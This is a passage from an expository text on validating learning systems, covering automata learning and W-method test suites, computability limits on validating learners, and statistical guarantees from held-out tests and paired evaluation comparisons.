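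*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the two kinds of question that L* asks. A membership query asks whether the target accepts a particular string. An equivalence query proposes a whole machine and asks whether it accepts the same strings as the target. The reply is either yes or a counterexample, which is a string on which the two disagree. L* assigns two strings to the same state until it finds a continuation after which the target treats them differently. If the teacher always replies with the shortest counterexample, L* learns the target as follows:

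| Proposed rule | States | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | *aa* |
| Reject exactly the strings that end in *aa* | 3 | *aabaa* |
| The target | 4 | yes |

L* does not produce the rival here, because it tests where each letter leads from each state it has found, which includes testing *aab*.

A final "yes" to an equivalence query confirms that the learned rule is correct, a signal that learning in the limit lacks. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) requires a method for exact identification to stop and make a single guess, which must be right. But whoever answers an equivalence query has to know whether the learned rule is correct, which is what the validator is trying to find out.

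Engineers use such algorithms to recover models of network protocols, smart cards, old software and neural-network controllers. They can run these systems but have no perfect teacher to ask. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, describe two substitutes for the equivalence query. One is to try random strings, which gives a statistical guarantee. The other is to build a finite test suite from the proposed machine. If all the tests pass, the learner stops. According to *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), the resulting model is then equivalent to the system on the sequences tested. A stronger guarantee requires an assumption about the system.

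### The W-method

The classical assumption is a limit on the number of states. M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently worked out how to build a test suite under this assumption, in 1973 and 1978. Their construction is now called the W-method, and Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a version for machines that accept or reject strings. It has three ingredients:

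1. A set C of strings that together lead to every state of the learned machine. For the rival, C can be the empty string, *a* and *aa*.
2. A set W of endings that distinguish every pair of its states. For the rival, the empty string and *a* are enough. With these two endings, the first state gives accept and accept, the second accept and reject, and the third reject and reject.
3. A number *k*, which is how many more states the target may have than the learned machine.

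The suite contains every string made of a member of C, then at most *k* + 1 arbitrary letters, then a member of W. One of the arbitrary letters lets the suite test every transition, or step from one state to the next, and the other *k* let it reach any extra states.

If the target has at most four states, *k* is 1. The construction then gives 23 distinct strings:

| Length | Strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) |
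| 1 | *a*, *b* |
| 2 | *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *bb* |
| 3 | *aaa*, *aab*, *aba*, *abb*, *baa*, *bba* |
| 4 | *aaaa*, *aaab*, *aaba*, *aabb*, *abaa*, *abba* |
| 5 | *aaaaa*, *aaaba*, *aabaa*, *aabba* |

Seven of these strings contain *aab*, so the rival fails seven tests.

To see why the method works, suppose the target agrees with the learned machine on the whole suite. The strings in C must then lead to at least as many different states in the target as in the learned machine, since the endings in W distinguish them. The target has at most *k* other states. As long as any of these remain unreached, at least one is a single letter away from a state already reached, so *k* letters are enough to reach them all. One more letter tries every transition from every state, and the endings in W are used to check that each transition leads to a state matching the one in the learned machine. If every transition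 matches, the two machines pass through matching states on strings of any length and give the same answers.

A wrong rule can pass every test if the limit is too low. If the validator assumes that the target has only three states, the suite shrinks to 11 strings. These happen to include *aab*, so they still expose the rival, but they do not expose the second rule in the L* example, which rejects exactly the strings that end in *aa*. That rule also has three states, the same C and W work for it, and it agrees with the target on all 11 strings. It fails only *aabaa* among the 23 strings in the larger suite.

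Once the learner has found the target, the validator can prove it correct, assuming a limit of four states. C must now also contain *aab*, W must contain *aa*, and the suite has 19 strings. The longer list from the previous section, with (*bbbbb*, 0) in front of the target's entries, would also pass these 19 tests. Its smallest machine has 13 states, so only the four-state limit excludes it.

### Who guarantees the limit?

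Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, tested a design against a correct version that nobody had yet written down as a machine. His method starts by estimating how many states the correct version has, which he says takes "human judgment", usually based on the design at hand. He tried the method on three systems, each time assuming that the correct version had exactly as many states as the design. About 400 test sequences for a graphics command language revealed eight errors. For a process control system, 48 sequences revealed a subtle error that two common ways of choosing tests could have missed. For a telephone system, he had checked only a few of the 135 sequences and had found no errors. The method was good at finding errors, but to conclude that none remained, one would also have to trust the estimated number of states.

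A more cautious estimate is expensive. For the rival, each additional state roughly doubles the suite, which has 12 × 2ᵏ − 1 strings:

| Most states the target may have | Strings in the suite |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 23 |
| 5 | 47 |
| 6 | 95 |
| 10 | 1,535 |
| 20 | 1,572,863 |

With more than two letters the growth is faster still.

No method can avoid this growth in the worst case. The mathematician and computer scientist Edward Moore used combination locks as an example in 1956. With only about ten extra states, a machine can behave like the rival unless the string begins with a secret ten-letter code. There are 1,024 possible codes, and each test string begins with only one of them, so ruling out every such machine takes at least 1,024 strings. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) notes that the W-method is optimal in the worst case, and treats the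 number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the system.

Peleska (2008) points out in a tutorial that every real computer has a limited number of states, but that this limit is far too large for tests of this kind. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a small limit usually can't be sensibly justified for a black box, because one extra yes-or-no variable in the program can double the number of states.

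Passing the suite proves that either the learned rule is correct or the target has more states than the limit allows. It does not confirm the limit, since a machine with a long enough secret code would pass too. How likely the target is to exceed the limit depends on what the validator knows about how the target came about.

### Smaller suites and other assumptions

Researchers have recently tried to replace the limit on states with assumptions that are easier to believe or take less work to use. Vaandrager and Melse assume that any extra state can be reached from a state that C reaches by at most *k* letters. They prove that the W-method's existing suites are also complete under this assumption, even though there can then be very many extra states. One learned model of an internet server has 55 states and 13 possible inputs. With *k* = 2, the old guarantee covered systems with up to 57 states,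 while the new one covers some with as many as 9,309.

The list with *bbbbb* at the front illustrates the difference. To exclude every wrong machine with up to 13 states, the target's suite would need 10,239 strings. But every state of this machine is within four letters of a state that C reaches, so the 319-string suite for *k* = 4 is guaranteed to detect it. That suite would still miss a secret code of ten letters, because most of its states are too far from those that C reaches. Vaandrager and Melse do not establish how often real faults satisfy their assumption. They also show that three other well-known methods for building test suites do not always give the wider guarantee.

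Kruger and colleagues shorten test suites by guessing which inputs matter. In their example, a coffee machine has a button for espresso and another for tea, which it never dispenses. Leaving both buttons out of the middle part of each test shrinks the suite from 112 tests to 12. The shorter suite is complete only if the omitted inputs are not needed to reach new states, which a tester cannot check from outside. They therefore combine several shortened suites and favour those that have already found counterexamples. This helped only a little on small and medium-sized models, but it allowed them to learn some large industrial systems that had been out of reach.

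Using knowledge about errors is a safer way to reduce testing. For example, once a network connection has closed, every further message may produce the same error. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) prove in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that a tester who knows errors persist like this can end each test at the first error without losing completeness. If the tester also has a reliable description of some inputs that always cause errors, the tests can stop even earlier. In the experiments, limited knowledge made learning about ten times faster, and strong knowledge made it faster by several orders of magnitude. When the description may be wrong, the method mixes the shorter tests with the fuller suite. The description then affects how soon a counterexample is found, but the guarantee still depends on running the fuller suite to the end.

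## What must a validator know in order to validate a learning system?

A test suite like those of the W-method checks one learned rule. To test the claim that a learner succeeds on every target in a class, a validator instead picks a target from the class, gives the learner some of the target's values, and judges the hypothesis it returns. This is difficult because the class may have infinitely many targets, a learner that has not answered may be either slow or stuck, and a hypothesis may be wrong in a way that no amount of running it reveals. Grieser and colleagues worked out how much a validator would have to know to overcome each of these difficulties.

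### The validation dialogue

One validation procedure descends from the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a hidden partner to find out whether it is a person or a machine. In *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation*, Knauf, Jantke and colleagues (1998) accept the criticism that the test reveals nothing about a machine's intelligence. But they think it is a good model for validating expert systems, because it puts questions to a system and lets competent people judge the answers.

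Grieser and colleagues apply the idea to a validation problem in the sense introduced earlier, which is a class of targets, a learner and a criterion of success. The criterion may be LIM, TOTAL or FIN. Each round of the dialogue has these parts:

1. Test selection. The validator chooses pairs ⟨*j*, *t*⟩, where *j* is the number of a program that computes the target and *t* is the last input whose value the learner will see. Later rounds add pairs and never drop any.
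2. Experimentation. The validator gives the learner the target's values at 0, 1, ..., *t* and waits for a hypothesis. A validator who gives up waiting records that no answer came.
3. Evaluation. An expert marks the result 1 if it counts as evidence that the learner can learn this target, and 0 if it does not.

The marked results of one round form a validation statement, and the endless sequence of statements is the validation dialogue.

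In the running example, the enumeration learner sees the seven short strings at *t* = 6 and returns the rival instead of the target. An expert who gives a 1 only to correct hypotheses would mark this 0, and would keep giving 0s through *t* = 18. At *t* = 19 the learner has seen 20 strings and found the target, so every mark from then on is 1.

A complete test selection tests every target in the class on longer and longer samples without end. It may run only finitely many tests on functions outside the class and break off a series of tests only finitely often. An insistent validator always waits for an answer that would eventually come. A dialogue is successful if the selection is complete, the validator is insistent, and each target receives only finitely many zeros.

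In the formal version, φ*ⱼ* denotes the function that program *j* computes, φ*ⱼ*[*t*] its values up to *t*, *U* the class, *S* the learner and *T* the set of all pairs that the validator ever selects.

- The selection is complete for *U* if (i) every *f* in *U* has a program *j* such that ⟨*j*, *t*⟩ is in *T* for every *t*, (ii) only finitely many pairs in *T* have a program for a function outside *U*, and (iii) only finitely many pairs ⟨*j*, *t*⟩ in *T* lack the successor ⟨*j*, *t* + 1⟩.
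- The experimentation is insistent for *S* if the validator records *S*(φ*ⱼ*[*t*]) whenever *S* gives an answer on φ*ⱼ*[*t*].
- The dialogue is successful for *U* and *S* if both conditions hold and, for every *j*, only finitely many reports carry the mark 0.

In this setting, the validator chose the target and has a program for it, whereas most people who test a learner have only some of the target's answers. But the setting guarantees little. Success depends on the whole infinite dialogue, so it is still possible after a million zeros in a row, as is failure after a million ones.

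### Choosing the tests

A program can produce a complete selection for a class if and only if the class is exactly enumerable, meaning that some program can list programs for all the functions in the class and for no others. Grieser and colleagues state this theorem without a full proof, but the argument is short.

Suppose a program lists *g*(0), *g*(1), *g*(2) and so on, covering exactly the functions in *U*. In round *n* the validator selects every pair ⟨*g*(*i*), *t*⟩ with *i* and *t* up to *n*. Every target then gets ever longer samples, and every test uses a function in *U*. Conversely, suppose a program produces a complete selection. By condition (ii), only finitely many of the program numbers in the selection compute something outside *U*. A program with those exceptions written into it can skip them and list the rest, which gives an exact enumeration of *U*.

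The containment decision lists pass this test easily, because a program can write them all out in order of length. The self-describing functions, whose first value is the number of a program for the whole function, fail it, as Zeugmann and Zilles show. Any computable function can be made the tail of a self-describing one by putting a suitable program number in front. If a program could list the self-describing functions, deleting their first values would therefore give a list of all total computable functions, meaning those for which some program gives an answer on every input. But then the function whose value at *x* is one more than the *x*-th listed function's value at *x* would be computable and missing from the list. So no program can choose the tests for this class, even though a learner can identify each function in it from the first value alone.

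In computability theory, a validator can be given abilities beyond a program's through an oracle, an imagined source of correct answers to a question that no program can decide. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program stops on a given input. Grieser and colleagues prove that no oracle enables a validator to select tests for every class that is learnable in the limit.

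A variation on the emerald example shows this. The class now contains the rule "green before *t* and blue from then on" only when program number *t* never stops. A learner can identify the rule with certainty as soon as it sees a blue emerald. But listing the class exactly requires listing the programs that never stop, and no mechanical procedure can do that. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, because one could run program *t* while watching the list, and eventually either the program would stop or its number would appear. An oracle for the halting problem would make the listing possible. But that oracle cannot decide whether programs that consult it stop, so the same construction with those programs gives a new class that cannot be listed even with the oracle.

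The validator can sometimes avoid this obstacle by testing on a larger class that is exactly enumerable. The full emerald class is one, and a learner that succeeds on it also succeeds on the smaller class. However, a learner designed only for the smaller class may fail on the extra targets, which would not be a flaw in the learner. Testing on a larger class is not possible for the self-describing functions, since Zeugmann and Zilles proved that no exactly enumerable class contains them all.

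### Waiting for an answer

To be insistent, a validator must know when to stop waiting for the learner to answer. Grieser and colleagues represent this knowledge as a control function that gives the number of steps within which the learner must answer if it is going to answer at all. The function receives only the data in black-box validation, and also receives the learner's program in white-box validation.

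White-box validation of all learners requires knowledge of exactly the halting set, which consists of all pairs of a program and an input on which that program stops. If a control function gives a large enough number of steps for every program, anyone can decide whether a program stops by running it for that many steps, because a program that has not stopped by then never will. Conversely, someone who has the halting set can use it to check whether the learner will answer. If it will, running the learner to the end gives the exact number of steps, and if it won't, any number will do.

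No oracle makes it possible to validate all learners as black boxes. For given data, the control function must set a single step limit that doesn't depend on which learner is being tested, and some learner will always run one step past that limit before answering. The theorem is slightly stronger than this argument, because it holds even if the validator can replace a slow learner with a faster program that gives the same answers. Such a replacement doesn't help, since some learners return hypotheses that are too long to write down within the limit.

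A developer can, however, avoid the problem by wrapping a learner that may get stuck so that it always answers. Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues describe such a wrapper in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*. After *n* examples, the wrapper finds the longest initial part of the data on which the original learner answers within *n*² steps, and repeats that answer. If there is none, it reports that it has no guess yet. The wrapped learner learns everything the original learned, but later. It may also learn more. If the original proposes the correct rule and then gives no answer on any longer sample, it fails under LIM, which requires an answer every time, but the wrapper keeps repeating the correct rule. A successful dialogue with the wrapped learner is therefore no evidence that the original would have succeeded.

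### Judging the hypotheses

An expert who evaluates a LIM learner must find out whether the learner always answers, whether it settles on a hypothesis, and whether that hypothesis is correct. If the validator is insistent, the expert can determine the first two from the reports. To check the third, the expert can run a program for the target alongside the hypothesis, and any wrong output will eventually show up. But a hypothesis may also fail by giving no output on some input, which looks the same as a long computation.

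The expert therefore has to be able to tell which programs always halt, in the sense of producing an answer on every input. It is enough to tell this in the limit, by making guesses that may change finitely often before they become right for good. Grieser and colleagues prove that the following abilities are equivalent, whatever oracle the expert has:

- evaluating all learners on all learnable problems under LIM;
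- doing the same under TOTAL;
- doing the same under FIN;
- telling in the limit which programs always halt;
- learning in the limit every total computable function.

A program with access to an oracle A can evaluate all learners if and only if some learner with access to A can learn all of R, the class of total computable functions. This is the central equivalence, written [LIM ∈ EVAL]ᴬ ⇔ [R ∈ LIM]ᴬ. No learner can learn all of R without an oracle, so no program can evaluate all learners without one.

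The easier parts of the proof explain where the difficulty comes from. Suppose first that the expert can tell in the limit which programs always halt. The expert marks a result 1 if the learner has repeated its last hypothesis, if the guess that this hypothesis always halts has not changed since the last report, and if the hypothesis agrees with the target on all the values so far. Otherwise the mark is 0. If the learner settles on a correct program, the zeros stop, and in every other case they keep coming. (The formal evaluation function takes only one result at a time, so one has to read the definition as allowing the expert to look back.)

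Suppose the expert can evaluate every learner. Let *p* be any program, and let "always green" be the only target. We can build a learner that ignores its examples and always proposes the same hypothesis. To predict the colour of emerald *n*, this hypothesis runs *p* on the inputs 0 to *n* and then answers "green". If *p* halts on every input, the hypothesis is correct and the learner succeeds. If *p* runs forever on some input, the hypothesis never gives a colour for that emerald, so the learner fails. The expert's marks therefore settle on 1 exactly when *p* halts on every input.

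The link to learning comes from Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*. Someone who can tell in the limit which programs always halt can learn any total computable function like this:

1. Put all programs in a list.
2. After each example, take the programs that currently seem to halt on every input, and discard those that an example has already contradicted.
3. Propose the first program that is left.

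This is learning by enumeration with a filter added. A wrong program that halts on every input drops out when an example contradicts it, and one that never halts on some input drops out when the guesses about whether it always halts settle on "no". The converse, that a learner for all total computable functions yields a way to tell which programs always halt, is much harder to prove. The textbook section *Omniscient Oracles* describes the corresponding half of Adleman and Blum's theorem as "quite involved" and leaves it out.

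Adleman and Blum add another problem of exactly the same difficulty. An observer sees the values of a computable function one at a time and must decide in the limit whether infinitely many of them are nonzero. With emeralds, the question is whether blue ones will keep turning up forever.

All these problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, so an expert could be able to judge every learner's hypotheses and still not know how long to wait for them. Fortnow and colleagues describe how a learner can use an oracle for the halting set, by a method that goes back to Gold. After each example, the learner proposes the first program that stops with the right value on every input seen so far, using the oracle to avoid waiting for programs that never stop. It has to keep asking questions forever because it cannot tell when it has found the correct program. They prove that finitely many questions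 to this oracle are not enough to learn all total computable functions. Finitely many are enough with a stronger oracle that identifies the programs that halt on every input, but no oracle is enough if the number of questions is fixed in advance.

### What has to be known before testing starts

The theorem about evaluation concerns an expert who must cope with every possible learner. The requirement is much weaker if the expert knows something about the learner beforehand. Suppose every hypothesis is guaranteed to be a program that always halts. A program can then do the evaluation, because it does not have to guess whether a hypothesis will halt. It runs the hypothesis and the target on the inputs 0 to *t* and outputs 1 if they agree on all of them and the learner has not changed its mind.

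Behaviour alone, however, cannot establish such a property. For any learner and any finite series of tests it has passed, there is another learner that gives the same answers on those tests but returns a fixed wrong program on every longer sample. A validator who sees only answers cannot distinguish the two. Dötsch and colleagues therefore consider it very unlikely that black-box validation can succeed for learning systems. Access to the program helps only if the validator can use it to place the learner in some restricted family, because the results on waiting and judging show that the code of an arbitrary learner is not enough.

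What a validator knows in advance may concern the domain, as when a program can compare any two of the rules in question. It may concern the problem, for instance that every target is a containment decision list. Or it may concern the learner. Properties of the last kind differ in whether a test can at least refute them:

| Property of the learner | What a finite series of tests can do | What the property is worth if known in advance |
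|---|---|---|
| It answers after every finite set of examples | Nothing, since silence may be slowness | The validator can simply wait |
| Every hypothesis always halts | Nothing, for the same reason | A program can do the evaluation |
| Every hypothesis fits all the examples so far | Refute it, with one misfit | If the learner settles, its final rule is correct |
| It never gives up a hypothesis that fits | Refute it, with one needless change | A correct hypothesis is final |

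Tests cannot confirm any of the four. Someone has to establish them by reading the program and proving something about it.

### How a finite test became a proof

Conservativeness, the last property in the table, is why FIND's success in Dötsch and colleagues' experiment was conclusive for the two lists they tested. The other learner, IB2′, was a version of IB2 that the researchers had modified so that its notion of similarity could adapt to the data. IB2's own notion of similarity is fixed, which rules out every non-trivial list.

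For the target over *a* and *b*, nearly every sequence of 2,000 examples contained all 255 strings of length 7 or less. The other target used the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and its examples came from the 9,841 strings of length 8 or less, of which 2,000 random draws cover only about 18 per cent. Scoring covered all 797,161 strings of length 12 or less. FIND's hypotheses were still equivalent to the target by the end.

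The argument from this result to the claim that FIND learns the two targets runs as follows:

1. After 2,000 examples, FIND's hypothesis accepts exactly the strings that the target accepts.
2. Every further example carries the target's verdict, so the hypothesis will fit it.
3. FIND never gives up a hypothesis that fits.
4. Therefore FIND keeps this hypothesis for ever, on every sequence that begins with one of the tested ones.

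The validators could establish the first premise because a program can decide whether two containment decision lists accept the same strings. A perfect score on the words of up to 12 letters would not have been enough. If an entry rejecting strings that contain thirteen *b*s is added to the front of the target list over *a* and *b*, the new list also scores perfectly but differs from the target on longer strings. The third premise came from knowledge of the algorithm, not from the experiment. Without that knowledge, the records would also fit a learner that proposes something else at the 2,001st example.

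FIND and IB2′ also answer on every input, so there was no need to decide how long to wait for an answer. Conservativeness does not help in the same way when a learner is failing. IB2′ is also conservative, but it can still replace a wrong hypothesis at the next misfit.

### A learning principle that fails

*Validation of CBL Principles* (Beick and Jantke, 1999) tested a popular principle of case-based learning: use the system as it is, store a new case only when the system gets that case wrong, and change nothing else. The method did poorly in the test, and examining how it works made it possible to prove that it fails.

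The target accepts the strings that contain *aa* and do not contain *bab*. Written as a case base, it is [(*bab*, 0), (*aa*, 1)], which works like a decision list that rejects by default. The learner started with no cases and received the first 1,000 words over *a* and *b*, shortest first. If an existing case caused a mistake, the learner inserted the new case directly before it, and if the default caused the mistake, the learner added the new case at the end.

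The default got *aa* wrong, so the learner stored (*aa*, 1). It never stored (*bab*, 0), because the default already rejects *bab* correctly, but the target uses that case to reject strings that contain both *bab* and *aa*. The learner got these strings wrong one at a time and stored each one, starting with *aabab*, *babaa* and *aabbab*. By the end of the 1,000 words it had ten such exceptions in front of (*aa*, 1), and it would still wrongly accept *aabbbbbbab*. There are infinitely many strings of the form *aab...bab*, and none contains another, so each needs its own entry and no finite case base that this learner can build is correct.

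This argument refutes the principle for this target, which the 1,000 examples alone could not do because the learner could still have recovered later. Beick and Jantke report that the effect is common when they choose case bases at random, but it depends heavily on the target. With acceptance as the default, the same principle learns the running example perfectly. It stores (*aa*, 0) when *aa* arrives, gets *aab* wrong because *aab* contains *aa*, and inserts (*aab*, 1) in front, which completes the target at the ninth string. A validator who had tested only that target would have recorded a success.

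Beick and Jantke tried two repairs. Removing the default changed nothing, because the learner then stored (*a*, 0) and (*b*, 0), which served as a new default. In the second repair, the learner also forms candidate generalisations while collecting cases, using strings that its stored cases have in common, and discards any candidate that leads to a wrong answer. Afterwards it turns a surviving candidate that covers enough cases into an ordinary case and deletes the ones it covers. With a threshold of eight cases, (*bab*, 0) replaced all ten exceptions, and the learner found the exact target. Beick and Jantke present this single success as only a first hint that the revised method is valid.

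### Could the validator replace the learner?

In *Towards the Validation of Inductive Learning Systems*, Grieser, Jantke and Lange (1998) report as a key result that expertise in validation implies the expertise to solve the learning problems themselves. In their shorter paper, they say informally that whoever can validate certain learning devices can also replace them. They see this as evidence for the thesis that "validation is not simpler than doing the job itself".

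The theorem supports this only for an expert who can evaluate all learners. The word "certain" in the informal version suggests that the result also applies to an engineer checking a particular spam filter, but the theorem has no consequences for that engineer. Validation is hard because of the range of learners the expert must be prepared for, not because the learning problems are hard. In the proof with the emeralds, the only target was "always green", which anyone can learn by writing down one short program. Yet judging every conceivable learner for this target was as hard as learning every computable function, so validation can be far harder than learning. If the expert only has to judge learners whose hypotheses always halt, a program can do the judging.

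"Replace" must also be understood in a weak sense. A validator that replaces the learner searches through all programs in order and proposes the first that seems acceptable. If the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits, the validator may have to check about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ others first. This method succeeds in the limit, as the theorem guarantees, but it would be too slow for a practical task such as sorting e-mail.

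A proof that no program can evaluate all learners does not show that people can. Dötsch and colleagues come close to concluding that people must do what programs cannot when they write that human experts usually have to rate the results because computer programs generally lack the necessary expertise. Grieser and colleagues leave open whether humans have this ability, and would count it as evidence of human superiority over machines. The experiments provide no evidence that humans have it. FIND was easy to judge because a program could compare the lists, and Beick and Jantke needed only an ordinary argument about one simple algorithm.

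The theorems assume that the validator knows the target, but human judges may not. In the applications that Knauf and colleagues consider, nobody has a definition of the correct answers, and a question may have several acceptable ones, as when choosing a good move in chess. They describe the acceptable answers as a relation between inputs and outputs. A competent team of experts gives only acceptable answers and has at least one for every input. Nobody can inspect the relation directly, so the team's combined answers have to stand in for it. Knauf and colleagues conclude that validation can certify only that a system is at least as competent as a specified team of experts. A team that believed in the rival, for example, would fault the true rule for accepting *aab*.

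The negative result holds even if the evaluator can read the learner's code, has a program for the target, may run forever and may change its verdict finitely often, because the construction with "always green" still works. No program can validate all learners, so any practical method has to rely on some restriction, and it is only as trustworthy as the grounds for believing that the restriction holds. If the learner is a black box and nobody can supply such grounds, the claim under test has to be weaker. *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* describes the same problem in software testing, where a tester has no basis for estimating how many tests a black box needs. It notes that researchers in inductive inference responded with statistical techniques that tolerate some error in the inferred model.

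## How much does a score on held-out cases prove?

A weaker claim is that the learned rule is rarely wrong on cases like those it was tested on. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, built a theory of learning around such claims and asked what a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. A later summary, also titled *A theory of the learnable* (2018), restates his condition. With probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, the learned rule must reject at most a fraction 1/*h* of the cases it should accept, and it must never accept a case it should reject. The rival errs in this one-sided way, since it rejects *aab* but never accepts a string that the target rejects.

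The PAC definition introduced earlier allows both kinds of error and has separate numbers for the tolerated error rate, ε, and the risk of an unlucky sample, δ. If the learner chooses from a finite list of N candidate rules, and someone fixed the list before the data arrived, a short argument gives the number of examples it needs:

1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.
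2. It gets *n* independent examples all right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
3. The probability that any of the bad candidates fits all *n* examples is therefore at most N × e^(−εn).
4. This is no more than δ if *n* ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε.

There are 1,626 containment decision lists with at most three entries and at most three letters per entry. If one of them fits 1,039 random examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is at most 1 per cent. This gives the learner a point at which it can stop, which learning in the limit does not provide. But it may stop at the rival if fewer than one in a hundred strings contain *aab*.

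When N is 1, the same formula requires only about 300 examples. This applies to a held-out test, where the validator sets some cases aside before learning begins and uses them to test the one rule the learner returns. The extra 739 examples are needed only when the same data are used both to choose the rule and to test it.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

A held-out test treats each case as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability *p*, the rule's error rate. This is correct under three assumptions:

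- The cases come from the distribution that the claim is about. What a score means for other distributions is a separate problem.
- The cases are independent, so that one result does not make another more likely.
- The rule was final before anyone looked at the test results. Reusing a test to choose among rules breaks this assumption, and cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, tests several rules instead of one.

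The number of mistakes K in *n* tests then follows the binomial distribution, and the observed error rate K/*n* is unlikely to be far from *p*. Hoeffding's bound makes this precise:

1. A quantity that is never negative exceeds *c* times its average with probability at most 1/*c*. Applying this to e^(λ(K − np)), for any positive λ, shows that K/*n* exceeds *p* by ε or more with probability at most e^(−λnε) times the average of that quantity.
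2. Because the cases are independent, the average is a product of *n* factors, one for each case.
3. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), because a single result is either 0 or 1.
4. The best choice is λ = 4ε, which gives a probability of at most e^(−2nε²).
5. The same holds for falling short of *p* by ε, so the probability of missing by ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to δ gives the sample size

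*n* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Measuring an error rate to within 1 percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 cases. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes four times as many, while keeping it at 1 point and raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes only about 26,500. The number of cases needed does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the complexity of the rule, so it is the same for a three-entry list and a large neural network.

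Hoeffding's bound holds for every possible error rate, so it is usually wider than necessary. The exact binomial interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the observed number of errors. It excludes an error rate if, at that rate, either the probability of at least that many errors or the probability of at most that many would be below 2.5 per cent. For a rule that gets 90 per cent of 500 cases right, the interval for its accuracy runs from 87.0 to 92.5 per cent. The usual normal approximation gives nearly the same result, 90 plus or minus 2.6 points, while Hoeffding's bound gives plus or minus 6.1.

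The 95 per cent means that the method produces an interval containing the true value at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this particular rule is good, which also depends on what the validator believed before the test.

### When the rule makes no mistakes

On random strings of length 3, the rival is wrong one time in eight, so it passes 20 such tests with probability (7/8)²⁰, or about 7 per cent. A validator who had thought the target and the rival equally likely should still give the rival a chance of about 6 per cent after 20 passed tests. If the rival had seemed ten times as likely as the target, its chance would still be about 41 per cent. A validator who knew where the two differ could decide between them by testing the single string *aab*.

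A rule with error rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of making no mistakes in *n* tests. This probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 20 is almost 3. If a rule makes no mistakes in *n* tests, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is at most about 3/*n*.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
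| 1 in 8 | 23 | 37 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

The validator must choose between these columns in advance, or at least must not keep adding tests until the result looks good enough. To support a claim of one error in a million, someone also has to supply the correct answers for three million test cases.

### Failures too rare to measure

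Aircraft control software has to meet a far stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that only just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

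They then examine three ways around this. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The second is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take only 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller, which receives at least ten inputs every second.

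The third is to have separate teams write three versions and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. But the independence would also need testing. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if failures were independent. For highly reliable programs, even a test that found no shared failures would not establish independence. Three versions might fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often as expected from their separate failure rates, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

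Other specialists mostly accept the arithmetic but disagree about what to do next. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advises dropping claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns against giving up on measurement too readily. He argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

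Another reply is to pair a complex program with a second one simple enough to have a good chance of containing no faults. The pair fails only if the first program fails and the second contains a fault. Whether the second contains a fault does not vary from one input to the next, so one can multiply the two probabilities. If the first program fails on 1 in 10,000 uses and the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the chance that the pair fails on a given use is at most 1 in 10 million. Tests can support the first number, but the second is a judgement about a design or a proof. This approach therefore doesn't refute Butler and Finelli, who argue only that experiments cannot establish such reliability.

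### Comparing two rules on the same cases

Often the validator only wants to know which of two rules is better. Suppose one rule gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the other gets 880 of the same cases right. If we treat these as results from two separate tests, the scores differ by 2 percentage points, plus or minus 2.7, which could easily be chance.

But on most of the cases the two rules are both right or both wrong, so those cases give no evidence about which is better. Suppose the rules differ on 40 cases, and the first is right on 30 of these. If their error rates were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either rule, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand times. The paired difference is 2 points, plus or minus 1.2. The target and the rival differ only on strings that contain *aab*. Six such differences, all favouring the target,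 are enough to reject equal error rates at the usual 5 per cent level.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of comparison for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and the more correlated their scores are, the more precise the estimate of the paired difference. He also shows how to calculate the number of questions a test needs. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, it takes about 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A test of 100 or 200 questions is too small to separate models that close.

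### Error bars for language models

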